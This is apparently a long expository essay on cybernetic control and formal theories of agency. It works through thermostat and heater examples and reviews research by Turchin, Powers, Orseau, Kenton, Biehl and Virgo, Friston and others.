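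The difference appears when the tenants can choose whether to follow their rules. The combined cost is lowest if each heats by 7.5 degrees. A tenant who does this is said to yield, and one who runs the proportional machine is said to insist. The table gives the tailor's cost first.

| | Merchant insists | Merchant yields |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tailor insists | 2,601 and 2,450 | 2 and 98 |
| Tailor yields | 101 and 0.1 | 26 and 25 |

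Each tenant does best by insisting while the other yields, but if the other is certain to insist, yielding is far better than insisting too. Game theorists call this chicken, after drivers who race towards each other to see who swerves first. A player benefits from convincing her opponent that she is unable to swerve, which is true of a machine with a fixed rule. Two such machines produce the worst result in the table, and neither rule allows for a promise, a threat or a bargain.

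Fixed feedback rules have an advantage for prediction. They give the temperature and the effort at every step, while an equilibrium doesn't show how the parties reach it or how long that takes. The rules are also easier to identify from outside, because an observer can disturb a variable and measure the response. To infer a preference from behaviour, she has to assume that the parties are choosing well.

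## When each system controls the other

The tenants' machines in the shared workshop affected each other only through the air between them, but two systems can also act on each other directly. The project's pages leave open whether this mutual action is two one-way relations combined, as the joint page on Principia Cybernetica Web describes it, or a single equal relation, as Turchin and Heylighen suggest.

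Taken literally, mutual control is contradictory. If X controls Y, X may change Y in any way, while Y can change only the representation inside X. But if Y also controls X, Y may change anything in X, including its goal, its sensor and its rule for acting. The two relations are consistent only if they concern different parts of the systems, different times or different levels.

### Two barbers

Suppose two barbers, Anna and Ben, cut each other's hair at the same time. Their loops are:

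- Anna's scissors → Ben's hair → what Anna sees → Anna's scissors
- Ben's scissors → Anna's hair → what Ben sees → Ben's scissors

The loops share no parts, so there is no contradiction. Anna may do anything she likes to Ben's hair, and his hair affects her only through her eyes. The controller in Ben's loop consists only of his eyes, brain and hands. Anna has to leave those alone, because if she injures his eye, for example, he will cut her hair less well.

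The barbers also show how both descriptions of mutual control can be right. Within each loop the two ends differ, because scissors cut hair and hair has no comparable effect on scissors. But the pair as a whole is symmetrical, because swapping the names Anna and Ben leaves the drawing unchanged. The harmonic oscillator, which Turchin and Heylighen put in the same class, is symmetrical for a different reason. It has no separate representation, so the two ends of its only loop are interchangeable.

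Taking turns also removes the contradiction. Two surgeons can operate on each other because the one under anaesthetic controls nothing, provided the first patient recovers enough to perform the second operation. A tenant and her heater, by contrast, act on each other at different levels. She turns the dial, which changes the heater's goal, and the heater warms her skin without changing the temperature she wants.

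In *Epistemology*, Turchin gives DNA and proteins as an example of systems that build each other up. The DNA sequence determines which proteins a cell can make, while proteins copy the DNA and help determine which parts of it the cell uses at a given moment. Each therefore controls a different aspect of the other. But DNA is an odd controller because it performs hardly any actions itself. It better fits what Turchin elsewhere in the dialogue calls a code, an object on which the actions of another agent, its interpreter, depend.

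### Cable, window and dial

Powers describes a motor-driven gun that a control system holds at a set angle. Someone who pushes down on the barrel thinks it is stuck, because the motor pushes back just as hard. The operator can swing the barrel by turning a knob between two fingers, because the knob sets the goal angle. If someone turns off the power, the barrel falls to the deck.

The same three kinds of influence work on a room heater. Suppose its goal is 20 degrees, its gain is 99, and the room would settle at 15 degrees without the heater.

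| What somebody does | Heater's action | Room |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 4.95 | 19.95 |
| Cuts the cable | 0 | 15 |
| Opens a window, which lowers the disturbance from 15 to 10 | 9.9 | 19.9 |
| Turns the dial from 20 to 25 | 9.9 | 24.9 |

Anyone who could see only the coil would be unable to tell the open window from the turned dial, since both double the heat.

Cutting the cable is a direct change that bypasses the representation. Two machines that could each cut the other's cable would literally have mutual control, but only until one of them did so. Opening a window or turning a dial leaves the heater working, so these actions can be part of a lasting relation.

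### Drying socks on a thermostat

A lodger wants to dry his socks on the heater, and for that the coil has to supply 12 degrees of warming instead of 5. He isn't allowed to touch the dial, but he can open the window. With y = a + d, the heater's action is:

a = G(g − d)/(1 + G) = 0.99 × (20 − d)

To get 12 degrees of warming, he has to lower the disturbance, d, to about 7.9. The room then stays at 19.88 degrees, so nobody else is likely to notice.

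The lodger can feel the coil and open the window a little further whenever the coil is too cool, without knowing the heater's goal or gain. This makes him a controller too, with the heater's action as his observed variable. Suppose he changes the disturbance by 99 degrees for each degree the coil is below 12. If both adjust slowly enough to settle, the coil ends up at 11.93 and the room at 19.88. Both end up close to their goals because there are two actions and only two goals to meet.

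This would be mutual control if the sensor were strapped to the lodger's arm. The heater would control something in him at the same time as he controlled something in it, and each would affect the other's controlling parts only by changing a perception.

Steering a controller in this way works best when the controller is good. At a gain of 4, the lodger would have to lower d to 5 to get the same heat, and the room would drop to 17 degrees. At a gain of 99, the heater cancels nearly everything he does, and the heat it produces in doing so dries the socks. More generally, Powers writes in an essay on freedom that a successful control system "must allow external circumstances, to a great degree, to control its actions". For example, somebody who wants to enter a house does different things depending on whether the front door is open, closed or locked.

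### A knot over a dot

Powers demonstrated this with two rubber bands joined by a knot. A demonstrator and a volunteer each hold one end, and the volunteer tries to keep the knot over a dot. When the demonstrator pulls, the volunteer has to pull equally far in the opposite direction. If each of them puts a pen in their loop, they draw the same figure, but the volunteer's is rotated 180 degrees. The demonstrator can therefore make the volunteer draw an M by drawing a W.

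According to *Do it yourself*, a set of instructions for the game, the knot won't stay in place if the other player moves faster than the volunteer can react.

Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017), in *Control blindness*, showed people a 32-second video of the game and asked what the volunteer had been told to do. None of the roughly 100 visitors at university open days gave the right answer, and many thought the volunteer was drawing something. In an online version, 26 of the 203 people who had not seen the demonstration before were right. Directing people's attention to the knot hardly helped; 5 of 40 then gave the right answer, compared with 4 of 39 who had watched the pen.

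Willett and colleagues also fitted a control model to the volunteer's movements. The model receives only the position of the knot, but its pen traced almost the same figure as the volunteer's, with a correlation of .98. As in the tracking experiments, the correlation alone is weak evidence, and the estimated goal is more informative. The model fitted best when its goal was a point to one side of the dot, which reduced the typical error from 7 to about 3 per cent of the range. The volunteer saw the board at an angle from which a knot at that point seemed to cover the dot. The estimate comes from a single video, with six constants fitted to it and no second recording to test them on, but it is what we would expect if the volunteer was controlling a perception.

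Most onlookers did not recognize the volunteer's goal, and they presumably would not have recognized the demonstrator's either if he had been using the volunteer's hand to write a word.

### Chocolate syrup

Powers makes a similar argument about rewards. A parent gives a child a spoonful of chocolate syrup for behaving well, the child behaves better, and the parent concludes that the syrup caused the improvement. Powers replies that a spoonful of vinegar would not have worked. On his account, the child wants syrup and has found out how to make the parent supply it, so the child is using the parent.

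I think he is half right. The child controls the supply of syrup by behaving well, but the parent also controls the child's behaviour by handing out syrup. Each one's action is the variable the other wants to affect. The parent has an advantage because she made the rule connecting the two and can change it, while the child has one because the rule stops working once he has had enough syrup.

### Setting another system's goal

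Someone who sets a controller's goal can leave the rest of the work to the controller. Powers's hierarchy of control systems relies on this. At its lowest level he places 600 to 800 systems, each of which regulates the strain in one tendon and sends a copy of the sensed strain up the hierarchy.

This matches Turchin's scheme in the upward direction, because a lower system can affect a higher one only by changing what the higher one perceives. Downward control is much narrower than in Turchin's scheme, because a higher system can change a lower one's goal but can't rewire it. Powers leaves rewiring to a separate reorganising system, which changes connections at random for as long as basic variables such as blood sugar differ from their inherited goals.

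Several higher systems can share the same lower ones. Suppose that the angle of a joint depends on the difference between the tensions of two opposed muscles, and its stiffness on their sum. If one higher system has a goal of 4 units for the difference and another has a goal of 20 for the sum, the muscles need tensions of 12 and 8. The stiffness system contributes 10 units to each muscle's goal, while the angle system adds 2 to one and subtracts 2 from the other. Both systems reach their goals, although neither alone determines a muscle's goal.

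A person can change a heater's target temperature by turning its dial but can't set another person's goals directly, so the demonstrator with the rubber bands had to ask. Willett and colleagues place the volunteer's goal of following the instructions above the goal of keeping the knot over the dot. The request therefore worked much like the lodger's window, but at a higher level, by changing what the volunteer had to do to keep following instructions. Someone who didn't care about following them could have heard the same words and kept her old goals.

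### A new level above old controllers

Turchin finds such hierarchies more interesting than conflicts. When he defines a metasystem transition in *Epistemology*, he writes it as:

S → S′ = C * (S₁ + S₂ + … + Sₙ)

S is a system of some kind, S₁ to Sₙ are systems of that kind, and C is the new mechanism that controls them. Suppose 40 flats each have a thermostat, and the building's owner installs a computer that sets all the dials. Turchin would call the thermostat the scope of the transition and 40 its scale. Each thermostat still controls its room, but now has a controller above it.

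The new level can become the object of another level. Above the metamathematician who checks other people's proofs, Turchin places a person who shows that certain statements can be neither proved nor refuted. Only the thermostats fit Powers's picture closely, because the metamathematician doesn't have to set anybody's goals. Turchin's C may also copy, vary or combine the systems below it.

The formula is incomplete when the new system is a human society. A city council can set speed limits for drivers, but the drivers can vote the council out, so they can replace C as well as supply it with perceptions. The council and the drivers therefore control each other, and this is consistent because they control different things at different times.

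### What the other one thinks

The heater responds to the room but has no representation of the lodger. Mutual control gets more complicated when each system represents the other, including how the other represents it.

A complete representation of this kind is impossible if each system has to store it in full. Suppose Anna and Ben each store a copy of the other's representation plus 10 bits about something else. Each representation would then have to be 10 bits larger than the other.

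One way to end the regress is to stop copying at a fixed depth. Suppose two neighbours must each set a heater in the evening and can't adjust it overnight. Both want their rooms 12 degrees warmer than outdoors, and each heater warms the room next door half as much as its own. If one neighbour expects the other's heater to warm its own room by b degrees, she should set hers to 12 − b/2.

| Depth of reasoning | Expected from the neighbour | Own setting |
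| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 12 |
| 1 | 12 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 9 |
| 3 | 9 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 8.25 |

Someone at depth 1 assumes that the neighbour hasn't thought about her. If both neighbours stop there, each sets 6 and both rooms get only 9 degrees of warming. Thinking further doesn't necessarily help, since two people at depth 2 both overheat their rooms. A person does best when she thinks exactly one step further than her neighbour. At depth 2 beside someone at depth 1, she gets the 12 degrees she wants, while he gets 10.5.

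The other way to end the regress is a fixed point. The settings in the table approach 8, and a person who expects the other to choose 8 should also choose 8. If both expect this, both are right, and neither has to store the endless chain of thoughts that leads to 8. But they have to know each other's goals and how much heat the wall lets through.

Step-by-step reasoning may never reach a fixed point, even if one exists. If the wall let all the warmth through, the settings would alternate between 12 and 0 forever, although 6 each would suit both neighbours. In a penalty kick, there is no definite choice that both sides could correctly expect. If the goalkeeper knows that the ball will go left, he dives left, and a kicker who knows this shoots right. Game theorists have long pointed out that the fixed point is for both to choose at random.

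A system that represents the other's representation can also exploit it. Vladimir Lefebvre, a Soviet mathematical psychologist, studied this in the 1960s as reflexive control, in which one side influences the other's decision by supplying the picture of the situation that the other will base it on. One neighbour could say that he is leaving his heater off. If the other neighbour believes him, she sets hers to 12, and he needs only 6 instead of 8 to be comfortable. Her room ends up 3 degrees too warm.

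The lodger used the window to change the temperature of the room, and the heater's reading followed. The neighbour instead changes her representation without changing what it represents. He also needs to know more than the lodger did, because he has to predict how she will act on a false belief about him. If she suspects that the announcement is false and ignores it, they are back in the situation the table describes, one step further down.

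### Redrawing the world as an agent

The neighbours know there is somebody behind the wall. Fields, Hoffman and colleagues (2017) argue in *Conscious agent networks* that an agent could never learn from its own experience that it is interacting with another agent, and that any interaction between an agent and its world can be redrawn as one between two agents.

Their "conscious agent" consists of a set of possible experiences, a set of possible actions, a set of states of the world, and three rules. A perception rule takes a state of the world and the present experience and gives probabilities for the next experience. A decision rule gives probabilities for the next action, and an action rule gives probabilities for the next state of the world. Each rule is a Markov kernel, which for finite sets is a table in which the probabilities in each row add up to 1. The agent also has a counter that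 advances with each decision. The three rules correspond to M, U and F in the account of the heater, with chance added and the goal built into the decision rule. The mathematics is the same whether or not the agent is conscious.

We can redraw the heated room as an agent by treating the warmth from the coil as its perception, the movement of air and the loss of heat through the walls as its decision, and the warming of the sensor as its action. The heater's perception rule becomes the room's action rule, and the heater's action rule becomes the room's perception rule. The drawing then shows two agents, each with experiences and actions.

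Fields and colleagues justify this by arguing that an agent has only its own experiences to go on, so it can't tell whether a lifeless world or a second agent is producing them. They then require a theorist's description of the world to contain nothing the agent couldn't detect, and they postulate that the world consists entirely of agents. The requirement is much harder to accept than the redrawing. A heater can't detect the difference between a room and another heater, but an engineer can, and it is unclear why her description should be limited to what the heater can detect.

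When two of Turchin's relations are combined without restriction, each system may change anything in the other, so neither representation works as a filter. In the drawing by Fields and colleagues, both sides have a filter, because each agent's actions affect only the other's experiences. No agent can destroy another or alter its decision rule, which Fields and colleagues assume stays fixed for most of their analysis. All influence is therefore of the kind the lodger had with his window. The drawing leaves out the cut cable, and a turned dial can appear only as a change in what the agent experiences.

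Their simplest worked example also shows that a system can fit such a drawing without regulating anything. The example has one bit for experience and one for action, which gives four combined states. Fields and colleagues allow only rules that never send two states to the same state, and they count 24 such rules. None of these can regulate anything. A thermostat that switches on whenever it is cold sends both "cold, coil off" and "cold, coil on" to "cold, coil on", and this merging of states makes the outcome more predictable than the weather. Fields and colleagues say that rules which merge states, such as the logical AND, are not Markovian in this example. But these rules are Markovian by their own definition, which requires only that a rule assign probabilities to the possible results of each starting state. The general formalism can therefore describe a thermostat, even though the example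 cannot.

With the thermostat back in place, the drawing is still symmetrical, but the underlying tables are not. The heater's decision rule still amplifies a small change in a reading, while the room's rule still reduces the change it receives.

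## What the scheme says about agents, beside later accounts

In Turchin's scheme, the agent is the part of the controller that chooses actions. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Agent*, a page he first wrote in 1991, uses the word much more freely, defining an agent as "a representation of an action". An observer adds this representation to a description of events to stand for whatever performs the action. It has nothing to do with the controller's sensor.

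### An agent behind every action

Turchin writes that nobody sees agents, only what they do. We posit them to divide what happens in the world into pieces we can follow. He thinks we need the concept to separate a person's body, which physicists and biologists describe, from the way she acts.

Under his rules for positing agents, one agent may perform many actions, but an action can't have more than one agent. The agent of a complex action may call on "subcontractor" agents. If keeping the room warm is one complex action, the heater's circuit might be its agent and the coil a subcontractor. The rule of one agent per action is a problem when two tenants' machines together hold a workshop at 14.9 degrees. An observer who counts this as a single action has to posit a single agent, much as Taylor's Dee posited Con.

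Turchin calls the introduction of agents our first theory of the world. People modeled agents on themselves, so they explained storms and illnesses by spirits. Science got rid of the spirits, but in his view it kept the agents under other names. He regards a Newtonian force as an agent because it keeps changing a body's momentum.

He is willing to attribute even radioactive decay to an agent. In some ways decay fits his description better than a force does, because he also says an agent is the entity that "chooses between possible actions". A force has no alternatives, but a carbon-14 atom has about a 1 in 8,300 chance of decaying in the coming year. Saying that an agent makes this choice adds no information beyond that probability, since the agent has no perception to respond to and no goal that would make one choice better than the other.

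On this view, the thermostat has an agent simply because something switches the heat on and off. The answer to "Is it an agent?" is then the same for everything that happens, so the useful question is which agents are worth positing. The scheme requires more, because its agent responds to a representation and, in the fullest drawing, compares that representation with a goal.

### Two ways to look at one thermostat

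Joslyn shows how the same control system can look like a creature with a purpose or like a set of reflexes, depending on which part an observer ignores. He divides the system into the weather, the heater and the temperature of the room. For a heater with a goal of 20 degrees and a gain of 99, the three vary like this:

| Weather (room without heating) | Heating | Room |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −10 | 29.7 | 19.7 |
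| 0 | 19.8 | 19.8 |
| 10 | 9.9 | 19.9 |

Someone who ignores the middle column sees a room that stays near 20 degrees whatever the weather, as if it wanted to. Joslyn calls this intentional control, or the "magical" view. A driver has the same impression when cruise control holds the car's speed on hills. This view is useful, and sometimes the only one available, when the regulating mechanism is out of sight.

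To someone who ignores the last column, the heating looks like a response to a stimulus, rising by 0.99 degrees for every degree the weather gets colder. But turning the dial to 22 raises the heating by 1.98 degrees in any weather, so the response changes although the stimulus hasn't. Joslyn argues that the neat relation between weather and heating exists only because the heater holds the room's temperature steady. He thinks scientists are drawn to describing animals in terms of stimulus and response because disturbances and movements are usually outside the body, where anyone can measure them, while perceptions and goals are not.

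Joslyn identifies the first view with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which we predict what a thing will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The relevant alternative is the physical stance, in which we predict its behaviour from what it is made of and the laws of physics.

The match is incomplete, because a steady temperature suggests a desire but no belief. Suppose the heater's sensor reads 2 degrees too high, so the room settles at 17.72 degrees on the coldest night in the table. One observer might say the heater wants 18 degrees and perceives the room correctly, while another might say it wants 20 and believes the room is warmer than it is. Both predict the same temperature in any weather. To find out who is right, they would have to test the sensor, for example by checking its reading against a good thermometer.

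### Comparing two descriptions

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns Dennett's choice of stance into a calculation. It describes a system either as a device, by a rule that maps inputs to outputs, or as an agent, by a goal that its outputs serve. An observer gives the two kinds of description equal prior probability, then divides each half among specific rules or goals. As she watches the system, she updates by Bayes' rule, which raises the probability of the descriptions that predicted its behaviour well.

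A falling stone is poorly described as an agent, because someone who says that it wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola. AlphaGo, by contrast, contains a network that plays Go at a high level by reacting to the board, without searching ahead. Describing this network as a device would take a huge list of numbers, but stating its goal of winning takes one sentence. Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat "on the knife edge" between these cases, because its description as a device ("heat when it's cold") is about as short as its description as an agent ("keep the room near 20").

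Leaving out a single goal can change the probability an observer gives to a thermostat being an agent, even though the thermostat is the same. With two readings and two actions, there are four possible rules. Suppose the observer also considers four goals: as warm as possible, as cold as possible, near 20 degrees, and far from 20 degrees. Each goal leads to exactly one of the rules. Once she has seen the heater switch on when it is cold and off when it is warm, one rule and one goal remain, and the probability of an agent is 50 per cent and stays there however long she watches. If she leaves out the fourth goal as too silly, each of the other three starts with a larger share, and the probability of an agent becomes 4/7, or 57 per cent.

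Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each possible agent had one balloon as its goal and took the shortest path to it, apart from occasional mistakes. Each possible device's move depended on what was in front of it and its own last move, which allows about 280 trillion rules without randomness. The table gives the surprise of each path (the negative natural logarithm of its probability). A lower number means a better prediction, and a reduction of 1 means the path was predicted with about 2.7 times the probability.

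| Path | Surprise as device | Surprise as agent | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| To a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turning at every wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Toward one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, at 92 per cent |

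(For the path along the walls, the published likelihoods and the published final probabilities disagree about the size of the gap, though not about the verdict.)

The third path counts as an agent's even though it is nearly twice as long as necessary. That balloon was hard to reach, so even an inefficient route was better evidence of a goal than of a simple rule.

Two results show how much the classification depends on the observer's lists. The triangle that switched goals halfway counts as an agent only because Orseau and colleagues let agents switch goals for that path. With a single fixed goal, the agent description would have had a surprise of 92.1, and the triangle would have counted as a device. The verdict on the random path is even less informative. Guessing every move at random would have given a surprise of 138.6, which is lower than either description gave, so "device" was only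 the better of two poor explanations.

The method also needs to limit what counts as a device. If any computer program counts, a device can contain a planner and a goal, so describing an agent as a device lengthens the description by only the fixed length of the planner. Orseau and colleagues suggest a prior that also penalises computing time. They chose the paths themselves to show that the method works, and they did not check whether its classifications match people's, which they say would be worth doing.

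### What if the heater cooled the room?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, make two objections to this comparison. First, when a system has only a few possible behaviours, every description of it is short, so length gives no reason to prefer one, as with the thermostat. Second, the comparison considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe behaves just as something that wanted to stop the water would, but it would not adjust if the pipe were wider.

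Their own test is about such changes. They define an agent as a system that would change how it chooses actions if those actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit, for example, would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and one time in four it slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3, so the mouse should go right. If an experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left, or makes the ice so slippery that the mouse slides the wrong way three times in four, going left is better. A mouse that learns about the change over repeated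 trials and switches sides passes the test.

Further changes show what the mouse's goal is. If the experimenter stops the mouse's position from affecting whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops adapting to how slippery the ice is, because it no longer has a reason to. Its position therefore mattered only as a means. But the mouse adapts to changes in where the cheese is as long as its choices affect whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn this reasoning into a procedure that uses the results of such experiments to identify which variables are decisions and which are goals. They prove that the procedure identifies them correctly under strong assumptions, including that agents always choose optimally and that the experimenter can rearrange the causal links at will.

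Kenton and colleagues also apply the test to a thermostat. If somebody replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, and the room gets colder. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so it isn't an agent. But if its designers had known about the cooler, they would have built the thermostat differently, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They reach the same verdict on most systems trained by reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, because the training process adapts but the finished program usually doesn't.

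Kenton and colleagues consider it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. Joslyn's organism at the thermocline agrees well with this. Natural selection had to pick one of 3 rules out of 27, and the organism follows that rule without taking part in the choice.

A change of action is easily mistaken for a change of rule. On a night of −10 degrees, the heater in Joslyn's table supplies 29.7 units of power. If its coil becomes half as effective, it supplies 58.8 units and the room stays at 19.4 degrees. An experimenter who recorded only the power used each night might conclude that the heater had adapted to its weaker coil, but its rule is still to supply 99 units for each degree of error.

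The test's second condition, that the adaptation must stop when the actions no longer affect anything, rules this out. If somebody moved the coil outdoors and left the sensor in the room, the heater would call for 2,970 units on the same night and 1,980 on a night of 0 degrees. It would keep responding to the room's temperature even though its heat no longer warmed the room, whereas a person who wanted a warm room would give up.

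A slightly cleverer thermostat could pass the first part of the test by running its machine for ten minutes every morning, checking whether the reading goes up or down, and reversing its rule if necessary. It would then work with the cooler. But one could also say that it has a single fixed rule, "do whatever worked this morning". Kenton and colleagues deal with this by separating two levels. They measure the rule for a single trial after any learning has finished, so the morning's reversal counts as a change of rule. An experimenter who treated the whole program as the rule would say that the rule had not changed.

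### A problem that the thermostat solves

Kenton and colleagues ask what a system would do in another world, whereas Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, look only at its internal workings. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the true state is hidden. Each action affects the next hidden state, readings give partial information about it, and every combination of state and action has a reward. Solving the problem means choosing actions that maximize the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less.

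An agent, on this account, is a machine together with such a problem. The pair has to meet two conditions:

- Each state of the machine stands for a set of probabilities over the hidden states, and these change by Bayes' rule as readings arrive.
- The machine's output is always the best action for someone with those probabilities.

The hidden states and rewards don't have to exist anywhere except in the interpretation, and the machine never observes a reward.

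Biehl and Virgo adapt an example that E. J. Sondik solved in 1978. The machine's state is a number m between 0 and 1, which stands for the probability that the hidden state is 1 rather than 2. The machine takes action 1 when m is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise. Suppose m is 0, which stands for certainty that the hidden state is 2. The machine then takes action 1. In the problem, this makes the next hidden state equally likely to be 1 or 2, and a reading of "1" has a probability of 1/5 in state 1 and 3/5 in state 2. If the reading is "1", Bayes' rule gives state 1 a probability of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3), or 0.25. The machine's own formula also changes m from 0 to 0.25, so its next action is 2.

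The goal in this example has the wrong sign. In state 1, the published table gives a reward of 4 for action 1 and 0 for action 2, yet a machine that assigns probability 1 to state 1 takes action 2. Its choices make sense if the numbers are costs, and the title of Sondik's paper refers to costs. The mistake is easy to fix, but it shows that nothing inside the machine marks the 4 as a reward or a cost. We can rule out one of the two readings only by looking at the machine's choices.

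The crude thermostat passes easily. It has two states, on and off, and each sensor reading determines the next state. If the hidden states are "cold" and "warm", and the sensor always reveals which is true, "on" stands for certainty that the room is cold and "off" for certainty that it is warm. If the reward is 1 for heating a cold room or not heating a warm one, and 0 otherwise, the thermostat always takes the best action.

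Another interpretation fits just as well. The hidden states could be "too hot" and "cool enough", with "on" meaning that the machine is cooling. The same thermostat then solves the problem of keeping a larder cold. Biehl and Virgo accept this because they require only that an interpretation be consistent. An agent may have a mistaken model of its surroundings and still reason correctly from it. A rock also qualifies, much as the doorstop did earlier, because its only action is automatically the best.

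For Dennett, calling a system an agent is justified if the description improves our predictions. Biehl and Virgo instead ask whether the description is compatible with the system's physical workings. This assumes that we already know those workings, which they admit is a strong assumption. They also require exact updating by Bayes' rule, so a system that only approximates it doesn't count. The 2025 theorem for embodied agents, which both worked on, no longer requires optimal decisions.

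### A boundary made of probabilities

So far, somebody has always supplied the boundary. Orseau and colleagues assume a clearly identified system with inputs and outputs, Biehl and Virgo assume a machine, and Kenton and colleagues need an experimenter to choose the variables. Joslyn acknowledges that the choice of boundary may depend on the observer's perspective or on the scales of space and time.

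Supporters of active inference hope to find the boundary in the statistics of the world. In this theory, developed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, an organism's internal states behave as if they were inferring the causes of its sensations. The boundary is a Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates the inside from the outside in the sense that anyone who knows their state learns nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside. For the heater, the blanket might be the sensor's reading and the heat of the coil, with the circuit inside and the walls and weather outside.

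Such a boundary is symmetrical. Once its state is known, the outside gives no further information about the inside, and the reverse is also true, so the heater's blanket is equally the room's. The theory divides the blanket into sensory and active parts, but these swap names when seen from the room's side, as they did when Fields and colleagues redrew the room as an agent. The one-way influence in Turchin's scheme therefore has to come from something else, such as amplification or a goal.

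A real boundary may also fail to be a blanket. Suppose the heater keeps a log of yesterday's temperatures, and the room has thick stone walls that are still warm from yesterday. All influence between heater and room passes through the sensor and the coil. Someone who knows the sensor's present reading and the coil's present heat could still learn something about the walls from the log, because yesterday's temperatures affected both.

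Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues (2022) made a broader criticism in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*. Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets as a property of statistical models, where they identify the variables one can ignore when inferring another. Bruineberg and colleagues argued that Friston's followers came to treat them as physical boundaries of living things, a step that needs assumptions the mathematics doesn't supply. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022) replied in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* that the theory is openly a way of modelling things that behave as if they were tracking their surroundings. This answers the charge of confusing a model with the world, but a blanket in a model still depends on which variables the observer chose to include.

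Biehl and Virgo object instead that in the original theory, the model that an observer ascribes to the internal states comes from how the actual surroundings behave, so it can't be wrong about them. But a thermostat that somebody has connected to a cooler seems to have a wrong model.

### Goals of one's own

A philosopher who cares about living things will probably find this view of agents too permissive. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) sets out three conditions. An agent must be an individual that distinguishes itself from its surroundings by its own activity. It must be the source of what it does, in the sense that it adjusts its own coupling with its surroundings. And it must act according to norms that come from its own way of existing, so that its actions can succeed or fail for the agent itself.

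A bacterium that swims toward sugar meets these conditions. It builds its own membrane, changes how it swims, and dies if it finds no food. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) also counts bacteria and all other living organisms as agents, but its working definition is weaker. It allows any agent to have any goal, and it requires only that the agent do something, where Barandiaran and colleagues speak of an "interactional asymmetry".

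The thermostat arguably meets the second condition, because it switches its own influence on the room up and down, but it fails the other two, because a factory made its casing and a person set its goal with the dial. The case is less simple if the heater's circuit stops working below −10 degrees. The heater then keeps itself running by keeping the room warm, so a cold room is bad for the heater too, but it doesn't make or repair any of its parts. A heater that replaced its own worn contacts would be a much harder case for Barandiaran and colleagues.

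Heylighen, Turchin's old collaborator, takes a more permissive view. In *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness* (2022), he treats a goal as an attractor, a state that a system returns to after any disturbance that isn't too large. He also requires the attractor to be far from equilibrium, so that staying there takes a continuing supply of energy. This excludes the ball in the valley and the damped spring, which need no energy to stay at rest, but includes the heated room, which would cool to −10 degrees without its coil.

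The view has an advantage over Turchin's scheme because it needs neither a representation nor a part that holds the goal. Its disadvantage is that an attractor belongs to the heater and the room together. Kenton and colleagues raise this difficulty about a similar proposal by Alex Flint, who defines an optimising system as a part of the universe that moves predictably toward a small set of target states. This definition does not specify which part is the agent and which is the environment. If an attractor were enough, the boiling water would also seem to count as an agent, because it stays near 100 degrees as long as the flame supplies energy.

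*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) may explain why these disputes don't end. It argues that a system's agency can be measured only relative to a frame of reference, and that each of the properties Barandiaran and colleagues require already depends on one. The thermostats above fit this claim fairly well. The probability that one of them was an agent rose from 50 to 57 per cent when the observer dropped a goal from her list, and whether the thermostat that tested its machine every morning adapted depended on what counted as its rule. But some frames are better than others. For example, an observer who drew the boundary through the middle of the coil would find the heater very hard to describe.

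### The verdicts compared

The accounts differ on what determines the boundary, where the asymmetry lies, whether an agent needs a representation, and where its goal comes from.

| Account | Boundary | Asymmetry | Representation | Goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turchin's scheme | The observer draws it | The controlled system reaches the agent only through the representation | Necessary | A value in the controller, separate or built in |
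| Orseau and colleagues | Known in advance | Only one side gets a goal in the description | Not necessary | The observer's list of possible goals |
| Kenton and colleagues | The experimenter picks the variables | The rule for acting depends on what the actions will cause | Not necessary | Experiments reveal it |
| Biehl and Virgo | Known in advance | Only the machine gets beliefs | States have to stand for beliefs | The rewards in the interpretation |
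| Active inference | A Markov blanket | None in the blanket itself | Internal states stand for outside causes | The states that the system tends to stay in |
| Barandiaran and colleagues | The agent's own activity | The agent adjusts its coupling | Not necessary | The agent's need to keep itself going |
| Heylighen | The attractor leaves it open | None between heater and room | Not necessary | An attractor far from equilibrium |

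Kenton and colleagues swap the heater for a cooler, which is a good test for all these accounts because it leaves the thermostat unchanged.

| Account | Thermostat with a heater | Same thermostat with a cooler |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Turchin's page on agents | Has an agent | Has an agent |
| Turchin's scheme with a goal | Regulates | Moves the room away from the goal |
| Joslyn's intentional view | Looks purposeful | No steady temperature to explain |
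| Orseau and colleagues | About even | A device, unless the observer allows the goal "far from 20" |
| Kenton and colleagues | Not an agent without its designers | Not an agent without its designers |
| Biehl and Virgo | An agent, with a suitable interpretation | The same agent, now mistaken about its world |
| Active inference | May have a blanket | May have a blanket |
| Barandiaran and colleagues | Not an agent | Not an agent |
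| Heylighen | Goal-directed, together with the room | No goal at 20 degrees |

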